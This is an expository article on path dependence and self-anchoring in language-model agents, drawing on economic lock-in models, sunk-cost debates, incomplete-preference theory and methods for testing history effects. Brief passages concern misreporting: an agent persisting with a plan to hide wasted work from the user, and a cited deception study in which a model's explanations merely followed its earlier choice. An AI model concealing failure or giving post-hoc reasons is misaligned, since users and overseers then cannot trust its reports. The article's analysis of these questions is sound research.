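# Path dependence and self-anchoring in language-model agents

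## What path dependence means for a language-model agent

A language-model agent uses a language model, a neural network that generates text, to carry out a task. The model requests an action, such as running a command or editing a file, receives the result, and requests another action until the task is complete. Such an agent shows path dependence when the outcome of a run depends on the agent's earlier steps, even from the same or an equivalent starting point. Economists developed the concept to explain patterns such as why almost every keyboard has the same arrangement of letters. It applies to agents because the model reads a record of its own earlier answers and actions each time it decides what to do next. That record may pull a later choice toward an earlier one more strongly than the information in it justifies, an effect that can be called self-anchoring.

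Suppose a user asks an agent to add charts to a website. Two software libraries, Alder and Birch, would do the job equally well, and the agent picks Alder. Some hours later a new requirement arrives, and the agent has to decide whether to stay with Alder or switch to Birch.

### How an agent's past reaches its next step

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step picks one, the software adds it to the sequence, and the computation starts again. At step *t*, the model computes P(xₜ | *c*, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where *c* is the text it received and x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the tokens it has already generated. Each generated token therefore becomes part of the context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output.

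Even a single decision therefore develops over the course of the model's reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) cut the model's written reasoning off at 98,310 points across 1,276 decisions and measured which action the model would take if it had to answer at once. The action it eventually took had an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the final quarter. Repetition of an action already mentioned did not fully explain the rise. Reasoning that weighed the options well would also converge on one of them, so the rise is not evidence of self-anchoring.

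An agent extends this process over many steps. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes such a loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory, and the user's request. The model responds with a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The software executes any tool call, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model writes to the user. If the user replies, the next prompt includes the whole conversation so far.

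Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. Codex's engineers chose this design so that the server can reuse its earlier computation, and when a setting changes midway, they prefer to append a message about the change rather than edit the earlier text. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the sentence in which the agent settled on Alder can stay in the prompt, word for word, for every later decision. The full sequence of actions and results in one run is the agent's trajectory.

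None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to a given text. Codex's requests are also stateless, meaning that each one includes the conversation and relies on nothing stored from the previous request. The agent's earlier actions can affect its next decision only through the context, notes stored elsewhere, or changes it made to its surroundings.

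A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so when a conversation approaches that limit, the software replaces it with a shorter version. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes a summary that keeps architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details and drops redundant tool outputs. The agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. In the charts example, the summary would probably keep the statement that the project uses Alder but might drop the search results that led to the choice, leaving the agent with its conclusion but not the evidence for it.

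Stored notes matter most when a job outlasts one session. Without them, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before" (Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*). The software can also store a number. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) kept a simulated emotional state outside the model and gave it momentum, so that it resisted abrupt changes of direction. More momentum produced more hysteresis, a lag in which the present state still reflects earlier inputs. With too much momentum, the state could not recover before the dialogue ended. The language model was the same throughout, so the software around a model can make an agent path dependent.

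A coding agent also changes its surroundings, often mainly through the code it leaves on the user's machine. If a dozen files depend on Alder, anyone who takes over the project has a reason to continue with Alder, including an agent with an empty context. This differs from a history effect, in which an earlier output changes a later choice by being in the context. Both can produce path dependence, and a finished run does not show which one caused it.

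Weights usually stay fixed, but *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Jiajun Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception. According to a commentary by Downes (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters learned to adjust its own weights and was tested on repairing a damaged version of itself. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares two ways an agent can adapt after deployment, through its context and through weight updates. An agent that can update its weights could carry its past there as well as in its context. The usual agent, which is the one discussed here, can adapt only through its context.

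### The concept in economics

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) defines a path-dependent sequence of economic changes as one in which much earlier events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. Its example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, arrived at something close to the layout by trial and error around 1870, while trying to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs soon avoided the jamming, but when touch typing appeared, its teachers taught it on QWERTY.

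David attributed the spread of QWERTY to three conditions. A typist's skills had to match the machine's layout. The system became cheaper to use as more people adopted it. And typists could not easily unlearn a layout, whereas manufacturers could change theirs at little cost. Each typist who learned QWERTY therefore made it more likely that the next would learn it too. David compared this self-reinforcing process to drawing balls from an urn. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

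W. Brian Arthur, an economist, gave the idea a simple mathematical form in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the working paper behind the better-known *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive in random order. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more rewarding as more people adopt it. The economic historian Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, illustrates the model with numbers. An adopter who prefers B gets a payoff of 10 from B and 8 from A at the outset, and every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. With n_A and n_B earlier adoptions, this adopter will choose A when

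8 + n_A/10 > 10 + n_B/10, that is, when n_A − n_B > 20.

Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who would have preferred B choose A, and the lead can only grow, which is called lock-in. Which technology reaches that lead depends on who happened to arrive early. Arthur calls such details, which the observer doesn't know, "small events." He calls a process ergodic if different sequences of small events almost certainly lead to the same final market shares. The process is not ergodic under increasing returns.

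The charts example is a close parallel. The agent's first pick between two equal libraries is a small event, perhaps decided by which token the sampling step drew, and every file written for Alder makes staying with it more advantageous. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, later described path dependence as a property of contingent, non-reversible processes. An uncompacted context is literally non-reversible, because an agent that changes its mind adds text and leaves the original decision in place.

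Arthur's adopters, however, are rational and well informed, and they choose the more popular option because it is better for them, so path dependence can arise without bias. Finding that an agent ends up with Alder whenever it starts with Alder therefore does not by itself show a fault in the agent.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate path dependence into three degrees by the harm it does. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but nothing is lost, as when someone parts their hair on the left once and keeps doing so for life. In the second, the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people knew of a better, feasible alternative and failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that markets often produce this third degree, and they disputed that QWERTY was an example.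 Puffert reports that they showed the evidence for a greatly superior keyboard came from dubious experiments. *Path dependence* (David, 2007) also distinguishes path dependence from lock-in to an inefficient outcome. An agent that picks one of two equally good libraries and keeps it is a first-degree case. If it later learns something that favours the other library, whether it should switch depends on a standard for justified persistence.

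*An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page, 2005) distinguishes outcome dependence, where history influences what happens in a given period, from equilibrium dependence, where history influences the long-run distribution of outcomes. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but a process can depend on history at every moment and still settle into the same long-run pattern. For example, an agent that chose Alder writes different code at each step from one that chose Birch, but both may deliver the same charts. Because an agent's runs stop, they have no long run in Page's sense. The nearest equivalent is the distribution of end states over many runs, where an end state is the final answer, decision or piece of work at which a run stops.

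The term is also used for two other processes. Machine-learning researchers call training path-dependent when the order of the data, or the random numbers from which training began, affects what kind of model results. Training ends before an agent starts work, and its history is the same for every run of a given model. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, apply the term to people who use chatbots. In about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users, they found that users formed habits of phrasing within a handful of sessions and then kept them.

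### Three patterns of dependence within a run

An agent can fail to leave Alder in at least three ways, and the experiments that detect them differ.

**Keeping to an earlier answer.** Before any code is written, a user asks an agent which library to use, and it recommends Alder. The user then shares a test in which Birch draws the required charts twice as fast. The agent still recommends Alder, but a fresh copy of the model, given the same facts without the earlier answer, recommends Birch. There is no code to rewrite, so the two cases differ only in whether the agent's earlier answer is in context.

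The agent has spent six hours on a workaround for a fault in Alder. Finishing with Alder would take four more hours, and starting afresh with Birch would take two. The six hours are a sunk cost, meaning time, money or effort that no later choice can recover. An agent that continues with Alder because of those hours shows the sunk-cost pattern, but one that continues because finished code would save it three hours of future work is responding to a real advantage.

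**Repeating past actions or errors.** The agent calls a function that Alder does not have, receives an error message, and makes the same call again. It has no position to defend and hardly any investment to protect. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured this tendency in small models and found that successive attempts within a trajectory "are not independent draws", because earlier attempts remain in context and push toward repetition. Three attempts in one run are therefore less useful than three separate runs. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) found a related weakness. In some situations, all five models tested produced concrete actions without first obtaining an interpretable goal. The surrounding text can suggest a next step, such as placing a book on a shelf, whether or not the task calls for it.

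One transcript may fit all three descriptions. An agent that writes "we have already built this on Alder" and repeats a failing command could be defending its earlier answer, giving weight to its past effort, copying the text above, or correctly noting that moving off Alder would take a lot of work.

### Three senses of "equivalent starting points"

The definition of path dependence compares runs whose starting points were the same or equivalent, and researchers can mean different things by that.

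In the strictest sense, path dependence is a difference between **runs of the same prompt**. Random sampling makes runs differ, but they can differ even without it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. The runs used temperature 0, a setting at which the software always takes the most probable token. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens and split at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

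The texts differed because of rounding. A server processes requests in batches whose size varies with demand, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which in turn affects the rounding. When the engineers made the order independent of the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that reason at length, rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and affect the accuracy of the answer. These rounding differences are small events in almost exactly Arthur's sense. However, variation between runs does not establish path dependence. If ten agents worked identically until the last minute and then each picked a library at random, their end states would differ, but not because of their earlier steps.

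Starting points can also be equivalent because **two agents reached the same state by different routes**. One agent chose Alder at once, while another began with Birch, abandoned it and rebuilt everything with Alder. Their project folders are now identical and the same work remains, but their contexts record different histories. Page calls a process state dependent when its possible histories sort into a finite number of states that contain all the relevant information, so that the route to a state no longer matters once the state is known. If an agent's state includes its whole context, these two agents are in different states and don't have equivalent starting points. It is more useful to define the state by the task alone: the files, the remaining work and the facts available to the agent. A difference in what the two agents do next is then due to the record of how they got there.

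In its loosest sense, path dependence means that agents facing **the same options after a different first choice** pick them at different rates. Suppose one agent picked the Alder library and another picked Birch. The user then discards both prototypes and asks for a new set of charts, with either library allowed and no old code to reuse. If the first choice had no effect, both agents would now pick Alder equally often. This comparison bears most directly on self-anchoring, but it is also the hardest to make fair, because a first choice usually leaves files behind that make one option easier to use. Even after the user deletes those files, the agent that worked with Alder may know things about it that the other agent does not.

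## When earlier choices should influence later ones

An evaluator needs a standard for what an agent should have done before calling its persistence with Alder an error. Under the usual standard in economics, the agent should choose, at each decision, the available option with the best consequences from that point on. Sunk costs are the same whichever option it takes, so they can't change which one is best. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, state this rule for rational agents "unhindered by limits on information processing". That qualification matters for language-model agents, which can read only a limited context.

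### A worked comparison

Suppose an agent has spent 40 steps on plan A. Finishing A would take 20 more steps and succeed with probability 0.3. Plan B would take 30 steps and succeed with probability 0.6. Success is worth 100, each step costs 1, and the agent pays for all of a plan's remaining steps whether or not the plan succeeds. The expected values are

Plan A: 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10

Plan B: 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30

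so the agent should switch. Charging the 40 past steps to both plans gives −30 and −10, and B still leads by 20. The job as a whole now has a negative expected value, but giving up would leave the agent at −40, so B remains the best choice.

Past work can still change the numbers in this calculation. If the 40 steps removed the faults most likely to sink plan A, its chance of success might now be 0.7, above the break-even probability of 0.5. Plan A would then be worth 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50, and the agent should stay with it. The 40 steps matter only through their effect on A's prospects, so they should carry no weight if they achieved nothing.

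A sound agent can therefore continue with a plan that it would not choose if it were starting over. Suppose A always had a 0.7 chance of success and needed 60 steps in total. At the start, A was worth 70 − 60 = 10, and B was better. After 40 steps, only 20 remain, so A is worth 70 − 20 = 50. To test whether an agent was right to continue with A, an evaluator would need to give a second agent the same half-finished project. A second agent given an empty folder could choose B even if the first agent made no mistake.

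### What else the past can contribute

The estimate of 30 steps for B may not include the work of removing A's changes. If that takes another 25 steps, B's net value falls to 5 and the agent should stay with A. A promise can have the same effect. If a colleague has built on plan A and switching would lose work worth 25 to the user, that 25 also counts against B, even though the agent does none of the repairs.

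Using up steps can also remove options. If the agent has a limit of 65 steps, it has 25 left, which is enough for A but too few for B. It should finish A, although B would be better without the limit. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) includes financial and time constraints of this kind among the reasons people can rationally respond to sunk costs, along with reputation and the information that past spending carries.

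The information argument needs the most care for language-model agents. *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence* treats past costs as a proxy for earlier estimates of value, which may have rested on evidence that is no longer available. Baliga and Ely attribute the sunk-cost bias to limited memory, because someone who has forgotten why they began a project can take the size of their investment as a sign that the reasons were good. An agent is in a similar position when a summary keeps its decision but drops the search results behind it.

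Suppose an agent chose the library Alder over Birch. Beforehand, each was equally likely to be better, and the agent's comparison had an 80% chance of picking the better one. If only the record of that choice survives, the odds favor Alder 4 to 1. A new test then gives a result that is twice as likely if Birch is better than if Alder is. The odds fall to 2 to 1, so Alder still has about a 67% chance of being better, and the agent should keep it.

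Two changes reverse that answer. If the agent originally picked Alder essentially at random, the record of that choice carries no information, and the new test puts Birch ahead by 2 to 1. If the original search results are still in the context, the agent can weigh them directly, and adding another 4 to 1 because it once chose Alder would count the same evidence twice. The clearest cases of self-anchoring are this double counting and giving any weight to an arbitrary choice.

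### The cost of changing a plan

When other people rely on a plan, how bad does the plan have to get before the agent should replace it? Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives an answer. Gaurav Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm. In the model, something has broken part of a plan with *n* remaining actions, and the agent can repair the plan or write a new one. Writing a new plan costs c_P and yields the best plan still available, worth V. Repair costs c_R and yields a plan worth Δ less. Repair changes a fraction δ_R of the actions, and a new plan changes a larger fraction, δ_P. Each changed action costs σ, because people have approved the old plan or other agents have arranged their work around it. The payoffs are

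Repair: V − Δ − c_R − σ δ_R n

New plan: V − c_P − σ δ_P n

and repair is at least as good when

σ ≥ (Δ + c_R − c_P) / (n(δ_P − δ_R)).

Suppose an agent can either repair a 30-action plan or make a new one, and that effort, plan quality and the penalty for changing actions are all measured in the same units. Repair takes 2 units of effort, changes 10% of the actions and leaves a plan 5 units worse than the new one. Making the new plan takes 3 units of effort and changes 80% of the actions. The agent should choose repair if the penalty per changed action is above (5 + 2 − 3)/(30 × 0.7), or about 0.19. If making the new plan took no effort, this threshold would rise to about 0.33.

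Tewari concludes that in the limiting case, where making a new plan takes no effort, only other people's reliance on the old plan can justify keeping it, and an agent with σ set to zero should replan after every disturbance. A language model can write a plan in seconds, so this case is plausible. But the conclusion depends on replanning always finding the best plan available. An agent that sometimes replaces a workable plan with a bad one has another reason to keep its current plan, and an appendix to the paper accounts for this by giving replanning a chance of failure.

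The paper also considers a series of disturbances. If every revision carries at least some fixed penalty, the best policy is to accept small mismatches between the plan and the world and revise only when they grow. Two agents in identical surroundings could then be right to follow different plans because they started with different ones. These results describe what an agent should do under the model's assumptions. Tewari checked them numerically against those assumptions but fitted no parameters to data from agents, so they give no evidence about how agents actually behave.

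### Whether a sunk cost can itself be a reason

So far, past spending has mattered only through its effects on present options or evidence. Some philosophers argue that it can also matter in its own right. In *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, Doody defines honouring sunk costs as choosing one option when, all else equal, you would have chosen another had you not incurred the cost. For example, someone who paid $100 for an opera ticket honours sunk costs if they go on a night when they would have stayed at home had they found the ticket in the street.

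Doody notes that this behaviour appears to violate separability, a principle in the theory of sequential choice. Separability requires an agent to choose at any point in a decision tree as it would if the tree began there. For a language-model agent, this means that a fresh copy with the same files, facts and options would make the same choice.

One defence of honouring sunk costs is that the tendency can be useful. A person who knows they have it can buy an opera ticket on Friday to make sure they go on Saturday, or show the ticket to a doubtful friend as proof that they will (Prindle Institute, 2022). Doody attributes the self-control argument to the philosopher Robert Nozick and reports Steele's criticism that it gives a reason to have the tendency but does not show that anything about going on Saturday makes it the better choice.

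Thomas Kelly (2004) instead argues, in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past*, that a present action can change what a past action amounted to, even though it can't change what happened. *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes an example from Kelly in which other people have made large sacrifices for a worthwhile goal, and one might prefer that those sacrifices not be in vain.

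Doody's own argument starts from the observation that people feel pressure to honor sunk costs in some cases but not others. People don't burn down their houses to get value from their fire insurance. Someone who asks a ticket booth to change a $1,000 bill and mistakenly receives nine $100 bills and an opera ticket has also lost $100, but Doody would feel no pressure to go to the opera. On this account, the pressure arises when carrying on helps to hide "diachronic misfortune", which means having acted in a way that turned out worse, by one's own lights, than an alternative would have. Visible misfortune suggests that a person is unpredictable or bets badly, either of which makes them a less attractive teammate. Doody argues that social creatures have come to want to hide such failures as an end in itself, and that acting on this desire is reasonable when nothing outweighs it.

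These arguments have less force for an agent that works on someone else's behalf. Kelly's point still applies, but only through what the user values. Suppose the user wants a former colleague's code to go into service, which will happen only if plan A succeeds, and values that at an extra 100. At a 0.3 chance of success, this raises the expected value of plan A from 10 to 40, which is higher than plan B's. The agent then has a forward-looking reason to continue. The agent should not act on Doody's reason, because the user needs to know that the first 40 steps achieved little, and continuing in order to hide it would be a disservice to the user.

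Much of the disagreement is about what may count as part of an outcome. If "finishing what I started" can be a benefit in itself, almost any persistence becomes rational. Doody recognizes this problem and compares it to justifying a poke in the eye by citing a desire to be poked. An evaluator can avoid it by deciding before the run which benefits count, based on the user's instructions and interests, so that an agent can't raise its score by later stating that it values consistency.

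### When neither option is better and they are not equal

The sums above put every outcome on a single scale, but a user may not have supplied one. Suppose Alder draws charts faster, Birch works better with screen readers, and the user has not said how to trade speed against accessibility. An agent's preferences are incomplete if it neither prefers one option nor considers them equally good.

An agent that prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have what Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls a preferential gap. A small improvement to one option shows which is true. In Thornley's example of two pots that each hold ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to one pot makes it the better choice, so the agent was indifferent between them. If the options are a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may still leave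 the agent without a preference, in which case it has a preferential gap.

Gaps in an agent's preferences matter because they violate completeness, one of the four axioms in a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. Under the theorem, an agent's choices can be represented as maximising expected utility, a probability-weighted average of value, if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that a rational agent must satisfy completeness. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leaves it worse off.

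Suppose an older release of Alder draws more slowly than the current one and has no advantages over it. The agent ranks the older release below the current one, but the difference is too small to decide between Alder and Birch. The agent starts with the current Alder.

1. It may swap Alder for Birch. It ranks neither above the other, so it may accept.
2. It may swap Birch for the old Alder. Again it ranks neither above the other, so it may accept.

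An agent that accepts both trades ends with the old Alder when it could have kept the new one. Its preferences also allowed it to refuse either trade, but they did not prevent the loss.

Thornley's remedy is a rule that the agent never chooses an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. The agent gave up the current Alder in the first trade, so it must refuse the old Alder in the second and keep Birch.

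The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the rule forbade one option for being worse than Alder and led the agent to another that was worse still. By transitivity, the second option would also be worse than Alder, so the rule would forbid it too. The agent could get stuck only if every option on offer were worse than Alder, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept Alder. Thornley argues that if the agent could not foresee this, a bad result may reflect its lack of knowledge rather than a fault in its preferences.

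This rule makes the agent path dependent by design. In a choice between Birch and the old Alder, an agent that has given up the current Alder must take Birch, while an agent that never had the current Alder may take either. The two agents differ only in their histories, so the pair violates separability, but neither has taken a loss it could have avoided.

A simpler rule is to keep what one has unless something strictly better comes along. An agent following this rule stays with whichever of Alder or Birch it starts with, even if it could switch for free. Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025), in *Choices without preferences*, also reject completeness as a requirement of rationality. According to IESE, Müller-Trede's business school, they hold that people with incomplete preferences can have good reason to stick with a choice they have made, because this keeps their choices consistent.

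### Objections to incomplete preferences

John Wentworth once argued that the keep-what-you-have rule never leads an agent to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Wentworth and Lorell withdraw that claim in *Why Not Subagents?*. They picture an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Two members, John and David, share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

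| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair can miss a route from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni that would benefit both. They could sign a contract in advance under which each gives up his veto with some probability. With the right probabilities, they end up with anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. Both gain on average, and the pair now acts as if it had a complete ranking. An agent with gaps in its preferences would therefore have an incentive to close them.

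Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list its weak points. It assumes that the members agree about which trades are likely to come, and that they plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. The argument is a serious objection to an agent that judges each swap in isolation, but it has less force against one that compares whole sequences of choices.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proposes a rule of the latter kind, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent considers the plans that are still acceptable and rules out any that was strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. In the library example, the plan that ends with the old Alder was strictly worse than the plan of keeping the current one from the start, so the agent rejects it. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule avoids sure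 losses and does not pass up sure gains, both when it replans at every step and when it reasons backwards from its predicted later choices. Only the proof for replanning at every step requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

Critics worry that such an agent might gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have set off towards the water. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answered that the rule merely moves all of the completion to the first step. Both sides agree that the first choice is open and that later ones follow from it, which is path dependence.

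Uncertainty raises a separate difficulty. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that sufficiently rich incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both of two plausible principles. Under Independence, if one gamble is better than another, it remains better when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. Under Negative Dominance, one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Suppose an agent scores libraries on speed and accessibility and prefers one option to another exactly when its average score is higher on both. A coin toss between a library scoring (4, 0) and one scoring (0, 4) averages (2, 2), so the agent prefers the toss to a library that scores (1, 1) for certain. But it prefers neither possible result of the toss to that library, which violates Negative Dominance.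 Anyone who accepts incomplete preferences of this kind must give up one of the two principles, and the memory rule does not help because the conflict arises within a single choice.

Not everyone accepts gaps. Thornley discusses a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, which uses money pumps to defend all four axioms as requirements of rationality. The book's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they also depend on whether the memory rule is a legitimate answer to the pump above. If it is, different end states from equivalent starting points do not prove that an agent is incoherent. Stronger evidence of incoherence would be a run in which the agent knew its options and still finished with something worse, by the user's measure, than an option it had turned down.

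A language-model agent can follow the memory rule only if its context records the options it has given up. If a summary leaves out that the agent once had the current release of Alder and gave it up, nothing in its context rules out the old release when someone offers it.

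## How to design a test that isolates the effect of earlier choices

An agent that picks the same option twice may have had the same preference both times, so counting repeated choices cannot show that the first choice influenced the second. An evaluator has to find out what the agent would have chosen the second time if its first choice had been different.

### Why repetition proves little

Economists met this problem in employment data, where people who worked last year are more likely to work this year. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) distinguishes two explanations. Under true state dependence, working changes a person's skills, costs or preferences, so an otherwise identical person who had not worked would now behave differently. Under spurious state dependence, past work only reflects lasting, unmeasured differences between people.

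Heckman illustrates the distinction with urns of red and black balls. Each person draws repeatedly from their own urn, and a red ball means they work. If the urns hold different mixtures that never change, past draws predict later ones although no draw affects another. If each red ball drawn adds more red balls to the urn, earlier draws do affect later ones. Heckman also describes urns whose contents partly change at random between draws, regardless of the colour drawn. Recent draws then predict the next one better than old draws do, again without affecting it. An agent's task can drift in a similar way as users add requirements, so a resemblance between choices that fades with time doesn't prove that earlier choices influenced later ones either.

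Here is an invented example. An agent chooses between Alder and Birch on many tasks, and then chooses again on each task in a fresh context, where no history effect is possible. Overall it picks Alder 70% of the time. If that chance is the same for every task, its two choices match in 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of tasks. Now suppose the chance is 0.95 on half the tasks and 0.45 on the rest. The average is still 0.70, but the choices match in

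½(0.95² + 0.05²) + ½(0.45² + 0.55²) = 70.5%

of tasks. An evaluator who expected 58% would conclude that the agent was sticking to its choices. Sorting the tasks by the first choice misleads even more. The agent picks Alder the second time in 79% of the tasks where it began with Alder and in 49% of those where it began with Birch, a gap of 30 percentage points with no history effect at all.

Heckman's remedy is to follow each person long enough to estimate a separate baseline for each. In data on married women, estimates that controlled poorly for individual differences greatly overstated the effect of past employment, although a real effect remained for women past the childbearing years. An evaluator can do the same by running each task many times and comparing runs only with other runs of that task, which removes the 30-point gap in the invented example.

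### The same trap in experiments on people

Psychologists have argued about a version of this problem since 2010. In a free-choice experiment, a design from 1956, people rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank the whole set again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall, which psychologists took as evidence that choosing changes preferences. Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that a choice also reveals preferences, which the first ranking measures with some error. Someone who ranks one print seventh and another ninth, and then picks the ninth, probably liked it more than the ranking showed, and a new ranking will tend to correct the error.

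Chen and Risen had 40 people rank 15 art prints, choose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, and rank all 15 again. Another 40 ranked the prints twice before choosing. The chosen print's rise plus the rejected print's fall averaged 2.20 places for people who chose between the rankings and 1.75 for people who chose afterwards. The choice cannot have caused the 1.75, because the second group made it after both rankings. When Chen and Risen repeated the experiment with 100 people and a more consequential choice, the figures were 1.94 and 0.94, and the difference was marginally significant (p = 0.06).

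They also showed how a comparison with 50% can go wrong. In an earlier experiment, children chose between two items they had rated equally, and then between the rejected item and a third. The children took the rejected item 37% of the time. Compared with 50%, this suggested that they had come to like it less. But if each child had a slight order of preference all along, three of the six possible orders fit the first choice, and the rejected item beats the third item in only one of those three. The expected figure is therefore close to a third even if preferences never changed.

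Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is false as stated, because people with fixed preferences need not produce a positive spread and can produce a negative one. They still reject the original design, since fixed preferences can produce a spread. They propose that a sound test must find no effect in simulated participants whose preferences never change, a criterion that applies directly to agents. Before running any models, an evaluator can simulate agents like the invented one above and check that the analysis finds no effect.

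Better designs have not settled whether choosing changes people's preferences. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49). However, *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021), a large preregistered experiment on decisions under risk, found no support for an effect of choice alone.

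### Assigning the first choice at random

The surest way to remove the selection problem is to assign the first choice at random. Some experimenters do this with people by making them believe they chose something the experimenter picked. With a language model, the evaluator can write the assigned choice into the context.

Suppose the evaluator of the invented agent does this, with 200 runs per arm. The agent next picks Alder in 85% of the runs that record an earlier choice of Alder and in 45% of those that record Birch. The coin ignores the agent's inclinations, so both arms contain a similar mix of tasks, and the difference estimates the history effect:

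0.85 − 0.45 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/200 + 0.45 × 0.55/200) = 0.40 ± 0.085.

The effect is 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 31.5 to 48.5.

This shows that the earlier choice matters, but the agent may be right to let it matter, because the record of a choice can substitute for evidence the agent no longer has. To rule out that explanation, the evaluator can add another pair of arms and tell the agent in them that a coin toss picked the library. Alternatively, the evaluator can leave all the original evidence in view.

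#### Prefilled or self-made history

In a prefilled history, the evaluator writes text and presents it as the model's own. This gives the evaluator exact control, so two versions can be identical except for the name of the library. Prefilling also takes little compute and can place an agent in a situation it would rarely reach by itself. Its weakness is that the model might never have written such text.

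A history the model generates itself avoids that weakness, and it need not bring back the selection problem. All runs of a prompt share the same context until the model generates its first token. If that first output is the choice, sampling acts as a weighted coin toss, and the evaluator can compare runs that started with Alder to runs that started with Birch within each task. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses this fact in a game in which a model must keep a secret choice. Every run had the same transcript until the model stated a choice, so no run had a secret of its own before then. Once a run had produced a choice, the model's later preference followed it in about 99% of branches. Its explanations followed that choice too, so asking an agent why it stayed with Alder cannot replace an experiment.

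The evaluator can combine the two methods by tossing a fair coin to assign a library, Alder or Birch, and then sampling replies from the model until one picks that library. Both histories then consist of the model's own words. If the model picks Alder with probability 0.95, getting a reply that picks Birch takes 20 attempts on average. A full reply usually contains reasons as well as a choice, so this method measures their joint effect. To isolate the effect of the choice, the evaluator can ask the model for only the library's name.

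### What to compare and what to hold constant

**Showing or hiding the earlier answer** tests its effect without requiring the experimenter to invent a choice. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) replaced the answer with "xx" in the hidden condition. The test is also relevant in practice, since the software around an agent could delete the same text. But deletion can remove useful information along with the commitment. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) removed the list of candidates already tested from an agent's prompt, so the agent could learn from those data only through a statistical tool. Whether performance rose or fell depended on the dataset. Staying close to past candidates may help where the best ones are near each other and hurt where the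 agent needs to search widely.

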